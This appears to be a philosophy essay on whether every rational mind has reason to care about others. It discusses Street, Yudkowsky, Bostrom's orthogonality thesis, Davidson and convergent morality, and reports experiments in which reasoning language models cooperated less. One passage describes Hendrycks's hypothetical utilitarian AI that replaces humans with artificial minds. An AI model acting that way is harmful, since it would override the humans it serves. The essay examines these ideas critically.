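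Korsgaard had already pointed out that Williams's condition doesn't exclude reasons that every rational being has. If some motive came with being rational, every rational being would have it and could reason from it. So Williams hasn't refuted Kant or Gewirth. But they need to identify such a motive, and the attempts to derive one from agency relied on premises that an indifferent mind could reject.

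### Street's coherent eccentrics

In a 2009 paper defending Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, Street discusses characters whose values are strange but consistent. One is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun. He has made no factual mistake, none of his other values conflicts with torture, and he would want it just as much after any amount of reflection. Street accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture people. This follows from her view, which she defends against realists, that a person's reasons depend on their own attitudes.

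This is hard to believe, perhaps partly because we picture a human being. A real cruel emperor would almost certainly have wanted some people's love, or resented cruelty to himself, and we could appeal to that. A Caligula with nothing we could appeal to would be much less like a person, so it is less surprising that nothing we could say would change his mind. His victims would still have every reason to stop him.

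These characters are also difficult to describe in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, discusses a version of the Tuesday man whose preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily arranges an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets it. Street herself notes that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. This makes him a poor example of a coherent agent. If he instead doesn't mind the operation even while it is happening, it is doubtful that he is in pain. The non-human reasoner in the station is easier to describe than the Tuesday man or Caligula, because it has no strange attitude to Tuesdays or love of cruelty and simply doesn't want anything for other people.

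A realist can accept that such a mind is coherent and still say it is mistaken, just as a detailed map of an imaginary country can be consistent but wrong about the world. Describing an eccentric therefore doesn't refute realism. Korsgaard would say instead that Caligula isn't coherent, because he values his own humanity and not his victims'. To answer Street's examples, her opponents must explain either how he contradicts himself or how a value he could never come to share gives him a reason.

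Some philosophers who broadly agree with Street hope to show that all social beings share certain reasons, because of what evaluating things involves for such beings. Even if they succeed, a mind that has never been social might have none of these reasons.

### A mind with a trapdoor

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about how minds are built. He says that an argument can't compel anyone by itself, because whether it convinces a mind depends on how that mind works. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. No law of physics prevents somebody from building a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The second mind would meet the same argument and reject it.

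Yudkowsky thinks people resist this because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the mind's program and overrules it when it is wrong. A mind has no such core apart from the program. He says that removing all of a mind's assumptions to get a perfectly unbiased judge would leave us with a rock. He is arguing partly against people who hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the true morality.

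The grey man example shows that no argument could convince every physically possible mind, but not that a mind could reason perfectly and remain unconvinced. If a pocket calculator with a similar trapdoor gave 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, we would say it was broken. If there were a sound proof that every mind has reason to help others, we could say the same of the mind with the grey man in it. A mind that cares only about theorems is a more serious problem for universal altruism, because it needs no trapdoor to follow every step of the proof and still not want to help others.

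### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. About 2 to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. So for any argument, there is probably a mind that doesn't accept it.

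Having many chances helps only if each has some probability of success. Suppose that each of *n* programs independently has a probability *p* of being an exception. The probability that there are no exceptions is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ*

With *n* at 2 to the power of a trillion, this is practically zero unless *p* is almost unimaginably small. But if an exception is impossible, *p* is zero and the formula gives 1, however large *n* is. For example, a huge number of even numbers greater than 2 have fewer than a trillion binary digits, and none of them is prime. Yudkowsky limits his general point to logically consistent properties. If Kant or Korsgaard is right, being fully rational is inconsistent with caring about nobody, and counting possible programs can't show otherwise.

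Most of these programs are also not minds in any useful sense. A random string of bits will nearly always do nothing or crash. Many of the rest would be minds that couldn't find a door or learn that fire is hot, so we can learn little about reason from their refusal to accept an argument. Suppose a mind needs a particular million bits to learn and plan well. Only one full-length program in 2 to the power of a million would then qualify, but the number left would still have hundreds of billions of digits. So there may be a vast number of capable minds, but we can't infer from the count what proportion of them care about others.

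### Minds that reject logic

Some people argue that if no moral argument can convince every possible mind, there are no moral truths. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a post on a forum that discusses Yudkowsky's work, replies that the same reasoning would also rule out truths in mathematics and science. Some possible minds reject even modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A, then B". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles persuades it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then B is true. The tortoise still won't accept B, and Achilles could keep adding such premises forever without convincing it.

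Other possible minds learn from experience in the wrong way or not at all. One such mind might think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If we asked why it kept using a method that always failed, it could reply that the method had never worked before. In Yudkowsky's example, two minds see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One thinks the next ball has a 5/7 chance of being red and the other thinks 2/7, yet both have followed the rules of probability from different starting assumptions.

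The post also describes an urn filled by a monkey that had a 1/4 chance of choosing red for each ball. If you know this, seeing three red balls in a row shouldn't change your estimate for the next one, because each choice was independent. A mind that treated every question this way would never learn anything.

None of this makes logic a matter of taste. A mind could reject all evidence that the earth is more than a few thousand years old, and this wouldn't change the earth's age. So if there is a reason to help the man on the bench, the existence of minds that will never accept it doesn't refute it.

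But this gives us no evidence that there is such a reason, since astrology also fails to convince every possible mind. And the comparison with science is less favourable to ethics than it first seems. In the comments on the post, one reader distinguishes arguments that could convince even a rock from arguments that could convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. No argument could convince a rock. The arguments for relativity probably could convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, because even one that wants only to make paperclips needs to get its physics right. But that mind could reject every argument for valuing life or justice and still make just as many paperclips.

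A defender of moral truth could say that a mind that misses moral truths isn't fully sane. Another reader raises this possibility and is told that the paperclip maker knows what is moral but doesn't care. Whether that is right depends on what "moral" means. If it means what humans approve of, the paperclip maker knows a fact about humans, as a tourist may know local etiquette. If it means what everyone has reason to do, the paperclip maker knows that it has a reason to stop but carries on. Nagel would doubt that it really understood that it had a reason to stop, and Williams would doubt that it had such a reason at all.

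### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. There are some exceptions. A very simple mind can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

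The thesis follows from Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without desires, but Bostrom doesn't rely on this view. Even if some moral beliefs could motivate by themselves, a mind might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. And even if every fully rational being would act on moral truths, a mind could lack this kind of rationality and still be extremely good at planning. The hospital example illustrates why the thesis is plausible, since its agents had the same causal model but gave the patient's good weights from 1 to −1.

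Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly that his thesis is compatible with most of the theories it seems to contradict. Kant knew that clever people can be wicked, and he would have said that they were acting against reason. A realist can say the same of an indifferent superintelligence. Constitutivists can say that it isn't a full agent, though Enoch would ask why it should care about being one. The thesis rules out the claim that all intelligent minds care about others, but they could all still have reason to.

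The thesis also doesn't cover which minds are common. Almost any combination of goals and intelligence could be possible even if evolution and training usually produced only a few. A mind's goals might also change as it learned and reflected, and the goals of different minds might tend to change in the same direction. Finding out whether they would requires evidence about how minds develop, which the thesis doesn't provide.

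### Davidson on recognising a mind

Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) gives a reason to think that there is a limit to how much minds can differ from ours. Suppose you meet a woman whose language nobody else knows. You need some idea of what she believes and wants to work out what her words mean, but you can't learn much about her beliefs and wants until you understand her words. You can only begin by assuming that she mostly believes what you would believe in her position and mostly wants things that you can see some point in wanting. If your translation implied that she thought rain was dry and longed to be hungry and cold, you would conclude that you had translated her badly.

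Davidson thinks this is more than useful advice for translators. If we could find almost no agreement with a creature, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs or values. Two people can disagree about whether to help the man on the bench only because they agree about much else, such as what a bench is and what pain is. If Davidson is right, many of the trillion-bit programs aren't minds, however cleverly they produce signals.

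This agreement need not include altruism, however. We could understand a mind that cared only about proving theorems. It would check its work, repair its hardware and buy electricity, and we would agree with it that a valid proof is better than an invalid one and that a power cut is bad for its plans. It would share thousands of our beliefs and many of our judgements about what is useful, but still be indifferent to people. Even a sadist agrees with his victim that the pain is bad for the victim, and inflicts it for that reason.

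Davidson might answer that concern for others is too central to remove without making the rest of a mind unintelligible. This is plausible for human beings, because so much of what we do involves our families, friends and neighbours, but less plausible for a mind that has never had any. To interpret that mind's actions, we need to see why it thought they were worth doing, and "it wanted the proof" explains this well enough.

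The first part of the argument is also open to doubt. Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* that there may be things we could never understand. He imagined people whose minds never developed beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could not grasp advanced physics, and a philosopher like Davidson among them might conclude that there was nothing there to grasp. We may be in the same position with some minds, so our failure to interpret them wouldn't show that they weren't minds.

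### The convergent morality thesis

Even if indifferent minds are possible, they might be uncommon. According to the convergent morality thesis, a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would want approximately the same things after ideal reflection, and we would end up thinking those things good. One effective altruist who defends the thesis gives it a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent two years earlier, but doesn't consider the figure robust.

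A "non-tiny fraction" is far less than all minds, so even if the thesis is true, the reasoner in the station could be one of the exceptions. It is also unclear how to measure the fraction. If we count programs, a mind that nobody will ever build gets the same weight as one that evolves on a million planets.

The defender's evidence comes mainly from humans. People who reflect on morality often reach views they could have justified to their earlier selves. If you had to give someone enormous power, you might care less about her current moral views than about whether she would work hard to find out what was right. The defender finds both points more persuasive when applied to people from similar cultures, but still mostly accepts them for people from distant ones.

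Minds with very different goals might agree on some rules. If one society valued paperclips above everything and another valued staples, both would probably forbid theft, because theft would interfere with production. Each would forbid it only to make more of its own product, and neither would need to care about the other's members, or even its own.

The defender thinks that much of human morality developed because it helped societies produce more people, and that we are gradually leaving this aim behind. On this view, the defender gives a 40 per cent chance that reflection would lead individual humans to significantly different values, a 15 per cent chance that it would lead many humans to agree but only because of human peculiarities, and a 45 per cent chance that it would lead humans to agree with at least some alien minds. The 15 per cent looks too low. Agreement among humans alone gets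 the lowest figure because it requires human minds to be unusually close to one another, but human minds are that close, since humans share nearly all their genes and spend years learning from other humans.

The 45 per cent is also well below 75, presumably in part because there is another route to agreement. Minds with different goals could reach a grand bargain, perhaps without ever meeting, as in Oesterheld's argument. If we simply combine the figures, this route would have to succeed about 55 per cent of the time when the first one failed, since (0.75 − 0.45)/0.55 is about 0.55. The defender calls such a bargain a realistic possibility but doesn't claim to understand the mechanism well. The bargain would produce cooperation between minds that might not care about each other.

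Readers raised several objections. One accepted that humans share some moral assumptions and some methods of making progress, but doubted that they share enough to converge. This reader suggested that conformism might explain the agreement we see, in which case we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have never had contact with. Another expected some convergence but thought that people often overstate it. A third pointed out that people's values might still be partly selfish after reflection. Two egoists could then accept the same principle and still want opposite things, for example if each wanted the last seat on a lifeboat.

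The worry about conformism also applies to human history. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that a general historical tendency for moral views to converge isn't enough to defend moral realism, and that anyone who appeals to convergence needs a genuine history of morality. If two peoples agree because one conquered the other and ran its schools, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right. It would be better evidence if they had reached the same view separately, for reasons each could explain.

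### Whether greater intelligence would make a mind moral

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists what someone has to believe to be confident that highly intelligent machines would be moral and therefore safe for us.

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AI systems act on them.
3. AI systems that know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on other considerations.

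Hendrycks accepts that all three of these claims may be true but thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on them. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34 per cent.

The second premise is about human safety, and an altruistic mind could still be unsafe for humans. Hendrycks imagines a powerful utilitarian system that replaces humans with artificial minds because they would produce more pleasure from the same space and energy. This would be disastrous for us, but the system might be acting out of concern for everyone's good. To conclude that intelligent minds would be altruistic, we instead need the premise that the true moral claims require concern for others, which is also uncertain. Hendrycks suggests that a system following Kant might never lie to people or kill them and still not care how well their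 lives went. He adds that humans who imagine themselves behind Rawls's veil of ignorance rarely consider that they might turn out to be cows, and that machines might leave humans out in the same way.

Researchers have begun to test whether more reasoning makes language models more or less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play a game in which each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or put them into a pool, which is doubled and shared equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed 96 per cent of the time, while its o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20 per cent of the time. The two models differ in other ways, but asking GPT-4o to reason in steps also made it contribute less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Piedrahita and colleagues, likewise found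 that models like o1 often failed to cooperate in such a game when some conventional models succeeded. These results are evidence against the idea that more reasoning reliably increases generosity. But the models may have treated the game as an exam question and given the textbook answer, which is to keep the points, and newer models may behave differently.

Language models are also not an independent sample of minds. The text they learn from includes religious teaching, advice on how to be kind, and game theory explaining why a selfish player should defect. A model's answer, whether generous or selfish, may therefore come from what people have written. If its answer matches our view that the man on the bench deserves help, that adds little to the evidence that other minds would think so.
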